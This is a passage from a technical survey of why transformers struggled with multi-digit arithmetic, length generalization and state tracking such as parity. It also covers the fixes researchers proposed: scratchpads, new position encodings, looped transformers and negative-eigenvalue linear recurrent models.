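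The tokenizer was also suspected. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) explains that a fixed vocabulary splits large numbers unpredictably, so the tens digit may be at the end of a token in one number and in the middle of a token in the next. Nye and colleagues had avoided this problem by putting spaces between digits. In *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023), a fine-tuned GPT-2, the much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, did very well on four- and five-digit addition and subtraction once the numbers were split into separate digits, but it did not learn to multiply.

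In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that reading digits separately doesn't guarantee good arithmetic. They gave small open models 16,991 multiplications and required an immediate answer to each. Google's Gemma 4 E2B, which reads one digit at a time, scored 28.8 percent, and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which packs up to three digits into a token, scored 25.0 percent. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B also reads single digits but scored 56.4 percent. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average, which fits the worked example, where the size of the answer is easier to estimate than the middle digits.

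*Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reports how well a model multiplied when formatting alone was used to help it, with padded numbers and reversed products in its training data. The model was right at least 99 percent of the time when one factor had up to three digits, even if the other had eighteen. Accuracy fell to 81 percent for two four-digit factors, 12 percent for four digits by five, and 2 percent for five by five. In long multiplication, the number of digit products in a column is never greater than the number of digits in the shorter factor, so these results suggest that the number of products to combine at once was a bigger obstacle than the length of the numbers.

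### Practising with steps, answering without them

Implicit chain of thought aims to get the benefit of written steps without writing them in the final answer. Bai and colleagues used it to train the two-layer network that went from under 1 percent to 100 percent accuracy on four-digit multiplication. They placed partial products and running sums between each question and its answer, then deleted eight more tokens of this working after every pass through the data. After 13 passes, the network gave correct answers with no working.

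Inside this network, attention in the first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text. Attention in the second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. The running total, sₖ plus the carry, was much easier to read from this network's internal state than from that of a network trained only on questions and answers.

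The failing network had quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in between. It got about 81 percent of digits right but only about 1 percent of whole answers. The numbers in this experiment were already reversed, with the lowest digit first, so reversal alone was not enough for the network to learn multiplication.

To test their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues dropped the written steps and added one term to the training objective that rewarded the network for representing the running total at each answer digit. Accuracy rose to 99 percent, which supports the diagnosis. The method isn't a general solution, because someone has to know how multiplication works to supply the training signal.

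Their claim that scale does not help is less well supported. It rests on a twelve-layer network that did no better than the two-layer one, but they also cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters reached 95 percent accuracy. That is not exact, but it is far above 1 percent.

A 2026 reply, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a line. It uses a grid instead, in which the cell in row i and column j holds aᵢbⱼ. The products move diagonally into a single column, where carries pass from each cell to its neighbour, so each cell needs information only from adjacent cells. A small network trained on binary numbers of two to six digits gave exact products in every test up to 4,096 binary digits, or 2,467 decimal ones.

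The result is striking, but the set-up simplifies the task considerably. The grid supplies every pairwise product in advance, and the training data show the correct next state at each step, so the network only has to learn how to move the products and add them with carries. The layout isn't enough by itself, since transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. The remedy therefore combines the layout with a new architecture that repeatedly applies the same local rule. The experiments cover only binary numbers.

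The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Long-range dependence is an obstacle for a transformer that has to produce the answer from a line of digits, but a different procedure can avoid it. Schoolchildren also avoid it when they write partial products underneath one another.

### Where the leading models stood in late 2026

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) compared ten language models on 31 October 2026, using 220 problems, 20 at each of eleven sizes. The numbers to be added had 10 to 1,000 digits each, and those to be multiplied had 2 to 20. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens, including its reasoning. The table shows results for the three leading closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three with public weights.

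| Model | 20-digit products (of 20) | 300-digit sums (of 20) | 1,000-digit sums (of 20) | All problems (of 220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 18 | 2 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 168 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 0 | 0 | 149 |

The three closed models got every product right at every size, and all their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Each model had one attempt per problem, so the difference between totals of 217 and 216 isn't meaningful. Most of the open models' failures came from running out of tokens, so their totals partly measure how concisely they work. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 failed, they finished well within the token limit and gave wrong answers that looked just like their right ones.

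Long multiplication of two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products before any adding starts. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a model would almost never finish without a mistake. The three closed models together answered all 60 such problems correctly, so if they used long multiplication, their error rate per step must have been well below one in a thousand, or else they caught their own mistakes. The formula pⁿ in the argument about compounding errors was sound, but developers were able to improve p, the accuracy per step. The errors on 1,000-digit sums suggest that accuracy still falls eventually as problems get longer.

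Writing out steps doesn't help a model that can't complete them. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in the comparison, solved 23 problems when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it solved only 3 and ran out of tokens on the other 217.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 leading models on three tasks, including multiplying four-digit numbers, and report that results were worse when the models had to answer without a written chain of thought. Without the chain of thought, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6 percent of the products right when given ten solved examples in the prompt.

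### Closed, or routed around?

With written steps, the leading models have closed the gap that GPT-3 and GPT-4 showed, even on random problems much larger than the original ones. Allowing written steps is fair, since people also use paper to multiply 20-digit numbers. Without them, the gap has narrowed but not closed. GPT-3 got most two-digit products wrong, while Qwen3.5-397B gets about nine in ten four-digit products right. Few people could do better in their heads, so this test seems less important for most purposes, though it matters more for learning what a network can compute internally.

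It is harder to say which change closed the gap in the leading models. Writing out the steps was probably necessary, since models that answer immediately still make mistakes on four-digit factors. But it was not enough in 2023, when Dziri and colleagues tested it on the best models available. Since then developers have used more computation on their models and added a training stage devoted to reasoning, and the October 2026 comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. The prediction that step-by-step answers would not be enough was wrong for products of this size. Part of the evidence for it still holds, because it concerned models trained on short problems and tested on longer ones, which is a separate gap.

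Calculators and computer code offer a third route. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) described experiments in which GPT-3 could call small programs to add numbers of up to 30 digits. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial chatbots now often use tools for large calculations. Such tools solve the problem for a user who wants the right number, but a correct answer obtained this way is no evidence that the network has learned to multiply. Bai and colleagues warn that some commercial models may multiply successfully because they use these tools.

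Mohsenvand built a system that falls between a calculator and a chain of thought. An ordinary program lays out the problem on a sheet and shows Qwen3.5-0.8B three cells at a time. The model, with added weights equal to 1.2 percent of its size, supplies each digit and carry. The program moves the view but never works out a digit. Since nothing else passes from one step to the next, only 2,446 views can occur, and the model gets every one right. Its arithmetic is therefore exact at any length, provided the surrounding program is correct. The system solved all 220 problems.

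A chain of thought can't come with the same guarantee. Each step can draw on everything written before it, and Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can then rule out an error on some longer problem. Even with exact arithmetic, a model still has to decide what to calculate. When a version of the small model had to turn word problems into calculations for the sheet, it set up about 7 percent of them wrongly.

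The dates suggest that reports of failure are a poor basis for forecasting. The scratchpad paper appeared in December 2021, seventeen months before *Faith and Fate* made long multiplication a standard example of what transformers could not do. The main part of the solution was already public, and Dziri and colleagues had tested it. The exact 20-digit products of October 2026 came just under five years after that first sign. The true lead time was probably shorter, since the leading models may have reached this level well before anyone ran that comparison.

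## Length generalization: many small fixes and no general one

A transformer trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits can add new 20-digit numbers almost perfectly and still fail on 40-digit ones. A child who has learned column addition can add the longer numbers too, because every column works the same way. Researchers call success on inputs longer than any in training length generalization. The GPT-3 model that Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned on multiplication did not generalize to longer numbers.

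Early progress was slow. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) lists four earlier attempts at addition. The best reached numbers 1.5 times as long as those in training, and the other three reached at most 1.125 times. Zhou and colleagues also found that models trained on ten digits and tested on eleven often summed digits adjacent to the correct ones. In a separate count, errors were about as common in sums without carries as in sums with them. Finding which digits belong together therefore seems harder than adding them.

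### More parameters did not help

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether scale would fix the problem. They fine-tuned versions of Google's LaMDA language model, from 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on two tasks. One was to tell whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The other was to follow a short program in which each line sets a variable to true or false, and give the value of the last variable. The training programs had 3 to 8 lines, and the test programs had up to 19. Models of every size behaved in much the same way. They were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on and got rapidly worse beyond them.

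Fine-tuning on written-out steps failed too. On long inputs the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which were no different from steps in their training data. Anil and colleagues suspected that the position encoding was the cause, so they padded the training examples with filler to cover all the distances between tokens. This helped, but a large part of the problem remained.

Prompting without fine-tuning worked better on one of the tasks. The largest LaMDA, with 128 billion parameters, received a prompt with a few worked examples about coins that people flip or leave alone, which is the bit-string task in plain English. Most of the examples had four steps, and the model continued the pattern for up to 20 steps with fair accuracy. It did much worse on the programs.

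Anil and colleagues think that transformers tend to learn shortcuts that process the whole input at once. For example, a network can count all the ones in a string and learn which totals are even, but this doesn't help it with totals that weren't in its training data. They also found that settings such as the learning rate hardly affected accuracy at the lengths used in training but changed it greatly at longer ones. A developer can't tell from ordinary test scores alone which kind of solution the network has learned.

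### Changing the position encoding

Vaswani and colleagues had hoped that their sine and cosine pattern would carry over to longer texts. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, found that it hardly did. A model trained on 512 tokens at a time improved with up to 20 extra tokens and got worse after about 50. They proposed a replacement called ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases. It adds no position signal to the tokens and instead lowers each attention score in proportion to distance:

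score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ − m(i − j)

Here qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ is the key of an earlier token j, and m is a fixed slope. A model with eight parallel attention operations in each layer uses the slopes 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, so a token ten places back keeps less than 1 percent of its relative weight at a slope of 1/2 and 96 percent at a slope of 1/256. The same rule applies at any distance, and the change takes a few lines of code.

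On Wikipedia text, an ALiBi model trained on 512-token sequences made better predictions when given 3,072 tokens. It also beat a sine-and-cosine model trained on 3,072-token sequences. But Press and colleagues traced most of the improvement to the way they had tested. They had cut the text into chunks, and the first words of each chunk have little context. Longer chunks mean fewer such words. When they gave every word a full context, ALiBi's error stayed about level as the context grew. ALiBi had stopped the collapse, but the model probably wasn't using text further back than its training length.

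A distance penalty works better for prose, where recent words usually matter most, than for tasks in which the relevant item is far away. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared encodings on ten small tasks such as copying, sorting and addition. In most tasks, training examples had lengths up to 20 and test examples had lengths up to 40. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and the popular rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, did poorly. The best model had no position encoding, an option known as NoPE.

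This is surprising, since attention by itself doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. But in a language model each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. If the token at position t attends equally to all of these, the marker at the start of the text gets a weight of 1/t, and the network can compute the position from that weight.

Later work makes the result look less impressive. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) calls NoPE's ability in these experiments extremely weak and only slightly better than that of explicit encodings. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that Kazemnejad and colleagues' models with absolute encodings, which give each position its own signal, were not trained on the higher positions. When training covers all positions, absolute encodings do better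 than NoPE. On one version of the copying task, neither approach worked at twice the training length.

Ruoss and colleagues introduced randomized positions in 2023 to expose a network to high position numbers without training it on long texts. For a text of 40 tokens, the method draws 40 whole numbers from a much larger range, sorts them and uses them as the positions in place of 1 to 40. A longer input then has no position numbers that are new to the network, as long as it fits within the range.

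Zhou and colleagues combined this with reversed digits and with FIRE, an encoding that measures distance relative to the length of the text so far. They also added index hints, letters that label matching digits, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. After training on numbers of up to 40 digits, their best model got more than 98 percent of 100-digit additions right. Without the hints, every encoding they tried failed.

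### Luck in the starting weights

That 98 percent came from the best of ten training runs. The runs used the same examples in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. All ten reached near-zero training error and added numbers of the lengths seen in training perfectly, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) describe these results as ranging from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to zero at 90.

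Zhou and colleagues then trained 15 models, pairing three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the data. Changing only the order of the data also made a large difference to accuracy on long numbers, although some starting weights gave good results with every order. Accuracy even rose and fell during training.

This instability makes a success hard to interpret. One good run shows that the network can represent a solution and that training can find it, so the failures aren't due to limited expressivity. But a method that works on one run in ten hasn't closed the gap for anyone who needs a dependable system. The instability also makes papers hard to compare, since some report their best run and others report an average.

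### Writing the columns into the positions

Two groups took up the alignment problem directly in May 2024 and had much greater success. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, gave digits of equal place value the same position number. For 653 + 49 = 702, they pad the second number and the answer with zeros and write the answer in reverse:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
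|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The units digits 3, 9 and 2 all have position 8, so the network can find a column by matching positions. The starting number, here 6, changes at random during training, so the network is also trained on the high positions that longer sums use.

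A one-layer transformer trained on numbers of up to 30 digits then added 200-digit numbers, the longest the set-up allowed, with a median accuracy above 95 percent across several runs. Training on numbers of up to 10 digits was enough to reach 70 digits. A six-layer network did slightly worse than the shallower ones, perhaps because a larger network can learn shortcuts more easily. Position coupling also worked for multiplying a long number by a two-digit one and for a task laid out on a grid.

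McLeish and colleagues' version, Abacus embeddings, restarts the count at the beginning of each number. They write numbers with the units digit first, so digits in the same position have the same place value. They trained on numbers of up to 20 digits for one day on a single graphics chip, and reached up to 99 percent accuracy at 100 digits. The models could still solve problems with 120 digits, but not many more, because the random starting points went up to 100 and training therefore covered positions only up to about 120. A developer can extend this range, but only before training. McLeish and colleagues also report success in multiplying numbers of up to 15 digits and in sorting short lists.

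Both methods require someone to know in advance which tokens belong together. That is easy for column addition, but nobody can label a contract or a computer program this way for every question a user might ask about it. The idea can also work for some other tasks. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) applies a variant of position coupling to the even-or-odd task with written steps, and reports much worse results on long inputs with ordinary encodings.

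### Repeating the same layers

A longer problem often needs more steps, but a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a small programming language without loops to predict which tasks will carry over to longer inputs. The tasks that do carry over tend to be those that one short program in this language can solve at every length. Such programs exist for sorting and counting, but none is known for ordinary addition.

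Looped transformers supply the missing loop by running the same block of layers repeatedly, with more passes for longer inputs. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, show how this works for copying. Each pass shifts the symbols one place to the right, so n passes move n symbols into position. The network only has to learn the shift, which is the same at every length. Binary addition takes n + 1 passes for n digits, and the even-or-odd task takes n.

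Fan and colleagues gave the network only questions and final answers. The network runs the block a different number of times for inputs of different lengths, which pushes the block towards learning a step it can repeat. Their looped models handled longer inputs better than the standard ones on all three tasks. But the training data must include the right number of passes for every example, so this method also needs someone who knows the structure of the solution.

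Looping works well with better position encodings. When McLeish and colleagues added loops and fed the original input back in at each pass, average accuracy on numbers longer than those in training, up to 100 digits, rose from 92.9 to 99.1 percent. Looping is a larger change than a new position encoding because the amount of computation depends on the input, but the looped block is still an ordinary transformer.

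### Is the position encoding to blame?

Most of these fixes assume that the problem is how the network represents position. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) takes this idea furthest. During training, its method draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each token and assigns the numbers to the tokens in increasing order. At test time, it spaces the tokens evenly over the same range, giving token i of n the position (2i − 1)/(2n). The tokens of a longer text are closer together, but their positions stay within the range used in training.

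On copying, this gave about 80 percent accuracy at twice the training length, while a model without position encoding reached about 20 percent at one and a half times the training length. Accuracy still fell as inputs got longer, and the models had only about 100 million parameters. On common-sense questions longer than the training texts, the average score rose only from 34.5 to 35.8 percent.

*Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) describes a test in which every position has appeared many times in training. Each input has 256 tokens, and the model must repeat a passage of ten tokens after a delay. The models were trained on delays of 15 to 25 tokens. They were accurate at those delays and less accurate at others. NoPE did best and the rotary encoding worst, as in the 2023 comparison. The models were small and the tasks artificial, but the result is good evidence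 that unfamiliar positions are only part of the problem.

Training itself may be another part of the problem. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained a 400-million-parameter transformer on texts of about 2,000 tokens. Its performance on longer texts peaked between 12,000 and 28,000 training steps and then declined, as if the network were memorizing the training length. Weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero to prevent overfitting, sped up the decline. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal signals during training, slowed it, but only when applied after the normalization step instead of before.

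They then trained SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, for a little longer with dropout, still on texts of about 4,000 tokens. Afterwards it could find a planted fact in texts 64 times as long. They had also restricted some of its attention layers to nearby tokens, so this result can't be attributed to dropout alone.

Training on related tasks can also help a model handle longer problems. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained a model on additions of up to 16 digits and two related exercises of up to 32 digits. The exercises were adding digits without carrying and marking where the carries fall. In the successful runs, the model could then do full additions well beyond 16 digits, often up to the length of the related exercises. Copying the first number, an unrelated exercise in the same format, did not help. Similar transfer occurred between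 text-editing tasks and between ways of solving mazes, though the results again depended on the starting weights. Nevermann and Gros found that a second task sometimes made results worse, especially with the rotary encoding, which Cai and colleagues had used successfully.

Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned successive snapshots of a small language model, and found that more pre-training led to better results on long additions and mazes. A 32-digit sum is long compared with the sums in the fine-tuning data but far shorter than the texts the model saw in pre-training. Vasylenko and colleagues tested inputs longer than the pre-training texts, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. General pre-training may help models handle inputs longer than the fine-tuning examples while making them worse at inputs longer than the pre-training texts.

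### Recurrent models have the gap too

Modern recurrent models such as Mamba-2 also break down on texts much longer than those in training, even though they have no position encoding and can in principle keep updating their running summary, the state, forever. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) traces this failure to the state. In training, the state starts at zero and is updated for perhaps 2,000 tokens, so the network is never trained on the states that arise later. In one small Mamba-2 model, the spread of values in the state had almost doubled by token 8,192.

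The remedy is to begin some training texts with the state left over from a different text. With 500 extra training steps, about 0.1 percent of the original training, models trained on 2,000-token texts kept predicting well at 128,000 tokens. Starting from random noise barely helped the larger models, which supports the explanation, since noise doesn't resemble the states that real text produces.

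Buitrago Ruiz and Gu expect simple interventions like this to make length generalization readily achievable in recurrent models, but their own copying test gives reason for more caution. A model trained to copy 50 to 100 tokens got 27 percent of characters right at 300 tokens without the new training method and 47 percent with it. Keeping predictions stable is easier than remembering everything, and a state of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information, so changing the architecture replaces one cause of failure with another.

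### Why no remedy has won

Almost every fix here changes a component, and several take very few resources. But the methods that extend addition furthest beyond the training length rely on a person to supply the structure of the task, as Fan and colleagues noted when they called Abacus embeddings and position coupling tailor-made. On exact tasks, the encodings that work on any text have mostly worked up to about twice the training length, with falling accuracy. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026) still found that different tasks needed different position encodings, and that none of seven theories could predict all the successes and failures.

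No general fix has been found, most likely because models fail on longer inputs for several different reasons. A model can fail because the positions are new to it, it can't line up the right items, it learned a shortcut, or its internal state has drifted. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others, so competing papers can all be right about their own tasks.

Developers of large models have mostly avoided the problem. The rotary encoding is still the industry standard despite its poor results in these tests, and Vasylenko and colleagues note that developers rely on further training with longer texts, which also extends a model's context window. The leading models got most 300-digit sums right in October 2026, but this doesn't show whether they can handle sums longer than those in training, because their developers have not said how long those were.

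The record for addition rose from 2.5 times the training length in February 2024 to more than six times in May. Most of that gain came from giving the network each digit's column position, so it was little evidence of progress on tasks without columns. A forecaster who looked only at addition would have wrongly concluded that the length-generalization gap was about to close.

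## Tracking a changing state: a proven limit removed by a small change

State tracking means following something that each new input may change. The simplest case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. A person can solve it for a string of any length by remembering only whether the count so far is even or odd, starting at "even" and switching at every one. Harder cases include following the pieces on a chessboard from a list of moves, or the value of a variable while a program runs.

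Anil and colleagues' fine-tuned models failed at parity on long strings, but such an experiment can't show that no solution exists. There are also theorems about state tracking, and some seemed to rule the task out permanently.

### What one pass can compute

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gave the first such proofs. One of them covers hard attention, a simplified version in which each attention operation reads only the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that a small share of the bits can be fixed to values that draw attention throughout the network, so that the output depends on at most a constant number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes the parity but not the output, so the network must get some long strings wrong.

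Hahn's result is weaker for real transformers, which use soft attention, the weighted average. In an average over n tokens, each weight is at most a constant divided by n, so changing one bit moves the final output by an amount that shrinks like 1/n. But changing one bit also switches the string between odd and even. The outputs for odd and even strings therefore move closer together as strings get longer, and the network's confidence falls towards 50%.

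The proof for soft attention assumes that the number of layers and the size of the weights stay fixed as the string grows, and that every operation responds smoothly to its input. Hahn pointed out that for any fixed maximum length, it is possible to build a transformer that gets every string right.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then built a two-layer transformer by hand that solves parity at every length. The first layer averages over the string to find k/n, where k is the number of ones, and marks the position numbered k. The second layer checks whether that position is odd or even, using a position encoding that alternates between +1 and −1. The network was right on all test strings of up to 1,000 bits. Its margin shrank as Hahn had predicted, but layer normalization, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread, can make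 the margin arbitrarily large. Hahn's proof doesn't rule this out because normalization isn't smooth in the sense the proof requires.

Ordinary training did not find this solution, so training seems to be the main obstacle for parity. The limits also depend on numerical precision, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*. If the numbers inside the network keep a fixed length as the input grows, a single pass cannot compute parity.

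*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a broader limit. It assumes that, for a text of n tokens, each number inside the network has about log n bits, just enough to store a position in the text. Under that assumption, one pass through a transformer can compute only what a constant-depth threshold circuit can. Such a circuit has the same number of layers of gates however long the text is, and each gate tests whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on. The class of problems these circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

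Parity belongs to TC⁰, but most complexity theorists believe that following five objects through a long series of shuffles does not, though nobody has proved it. Shuffles have to take effect in order, and a fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of consecutive operations. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any network as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, because the parallelism that makes training fast also keeps the computation shallow.

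Experimental results were consistent with this. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 formal-language tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols for training and 41 to 500 for testing. The best transformer across ten starting points and five position encodings scored 52.0 percent on parity, where guessing gives 50. A simple recurrent network and an LSTM both scored 100 percent. Because more data and training time didn't help on such tasks, Delétang and colleagues suggested that scaling might have hard limits.

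Their test added a second difficulty by using strings longer than any in training, and they suspected that the unfamiliar positions were to blame. They also required each model to answer without reading back anything it had written.

Much larger models still make mistakes when they answer directly. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answering immediately, got the parity of every string of up to four bits right but said that 11000 has an odd number of ones. The theorems don't explain this error, because they concern very long inputs and a network of that size could memorize all 32 five-bit strings.

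### Writing the state down

The simplest way around the limit is to let the model write the running answer after each bit. For the input 10110, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means "odd so far". To produce each new digit, it only has to look up the last digit it wrote and the next input bit and take their exclusive-or, which one hidden unit can compute. The text carries the state from one pass to the next, as it does with a scratchpad for sums.

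Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. They compared transformers with the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Whatever a Turing machine does in t steps, some transformer can do by writing t tokens. In the other direction, a Turing machine can reproduce the work of a transformer that writes t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. The benefit therefore depends on how t grows with n:

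| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most slightly more |
| about n | any task that needs only a fixed number of states, including parity and the five-object shuffle |
| a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results use an idealized form of attention and a slightly generalized normalization step. They show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* notes that a transformer with no limit on the number of steps can simulate any Turing machine.

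Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that the benefit of more chain-of-thought steps never levels off. The older comparison with Turing machines could only separate t steps from about t⁹, so it couldn't show that n² steps solve more problems than n. Le and colleagues showed that, from n steps upward, increasing the number of steps to a slightly higher power is enough to solve more problems. For example, some problems can be solved with n^1.01 steps but not with n.

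He and colleagues tested whether models rely on the steps they write. They trained small transformers to combine up to 128 rearrangements of five objects. Each rearrangement came from a set of 60, so a random guess is right one time in 60. Models that wrote the running result after each rearrangement solved the task at every length. When the researchers erased those steps just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without steps did well only on short inputs. Adding layers let them handle longer inputs, but their accuracy still collapsed beyond some length. Of the models trained to write a fixed number of steps, only those with one step per rearrangement solved the task.

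### Letting the sign flip

The other remedy changes the network, and it comes from recurrent models. An LSTM learns parity easily, but its update is non-linear, so training has to go through the text one token at a time. Newer designs such as Mamba and DeltaNet use a linear update, which lets a computer process many tokens at once. This also makes them attractive partners for attention in hybrid models. In the simplest case, the state is a single number s, and each input x multiplies it by a factor a:

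sₜ = a(xₜ) · sₜ₋₁

In Mamba, a lies between 0 and 1, so a state that starts positive can shrink or stay the same but never change sign. If a can go down to −1, parity has an exact solution. The state starts at s = 1, and a is −1 for every 1 in the input and 1 for every 0. The table traces the input 10110, and its last column shows what happens if each 1 halves the state instead.

| Bit | Factor a | State s | State if a one halves it |
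|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.125 |

The final state is −1, so the number of ones is odd. The halved state also depends on the number of ones, but after enough of them it becomes so small that the computer stores it as zero. The full update adds a second term, b(xₜ), but the restricted model still fails. On a long run of ones, its state either settles at a fixed value or grows until the computer can no longer store it exactly, while the correct answer keeps alternating between odd and even.

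Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn proved in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (May 2024) that no model with non-negative factors can solve parity at every length if its numbers have limited precision. In every model they surveyed, the factors were either non-negative or independent of the input. They noted that a negative factor would solve the problem but did not train a model with one.

Six months later, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues did so in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024). They replaced Mamba's original factor g(x), which lies between 0 and 1, with 2g(x) − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. DeltaNet multiplies its state by a matrix that shrinks it along one direction. They doubled the term that does the shrinking, so that the matrix can also reverse the state along that direction. (The eigenvalues in the title are the factors by which a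 matrix stretches or shrinks its characteristic directions.) Neither change needs extra computation. Since no factor is larger than 1 in size, the state doesn't blow up on long inputs.

The models were trained on the parity of strings of up to 40 bits and tested on strings of up to 256 bits. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect answers. In the best of three runs, the change raised Mamba's score from 0.000 to 1.000 and DeltaNet's from 0.017 to 1.000. A transformer scored 0.022.

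To test the change in ordinary language models, Grazzi and colleagues trained an original and a modified DeltaNet, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. The modified version trained stably without any adjustment to the learning rate. It was better than the original at predicting code and mathematics, where state tracking should matter, and slightly worse on trivia questions. It averaged 52.4 percent on a set of standard benchmarks, against 53.1 for the original. The same change made a smaller Mamba, with 370 million parameters, worse at predicting all of these kinds of text. So the change closed the gap on parity but made little difference to general ability, at least at this scale.

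### What the change leaves unsolved

The modified Mamba cannot even count modulo 3. Multiplying repeatedly by the same negative number makes the sign alternate between two values, but a count modulo 3 cycles through three. The natural solution is to rotate a point by 120 degrees at each step, which requires at least two numbers that affect each other. Mamba's matrix is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own factor and doesn't affect the others. Grazzi and colleagues proved that no stack of layers with real diagonal matrices can count modulo 3.

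DeltaNet's matrices do mix the numbers. With the extended range, each matrix can act as a reflection, and two reflections in a row make a rotation. On arithmetic in which totals wrap around as on a clock face, extending the range raised DeltaNet's score from 0.314 to 0.971, but Mamba's only from 0.095 to 0.241.

A single reflection can also swap two objects. A one-layer DeltaNet with the extended range learned to follow five objects through any series of swaps, while a five-layer version with the old range worked only slightly past the training length. When each step could rearrange all five objects at once, every model failed. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens helped a five-layer DeltaNet follow about 50 in a row. The extra tokens gave the network more steps to update its state, as a chain of thought does.

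An older model called S4D allows negative factors, but they are the same for every input, while Mamba's factors depend on the input but are never negative. The existing proofs left open whether a model needs both properties in the same layer or could get them by stacking S4D and Mamba layers. The proofs relied on strings made up entirely of ones, and an S4D layer that flips its sign at every step gives the right answer on those strings.

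Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025), in *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs*, used strings such as 010101 instead, where each pair 01 should flip the answer. In a Mamba layer, each pair multiplies the state by two non-negative numbers, so the state settles down as before. An S4D layer can flip its state, but it does so whether the bit is a one or a zero. The researchers proved that combining the two kinds of layer fails for diagonal models. In their experiment, a two-layer mixture was perfect on 8-bit strings but scored 50 percent on longer ones. For this family of models, the negative factor and the dependence on the input apparently have to be in the same layer.

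### Reading an impossibility theorem

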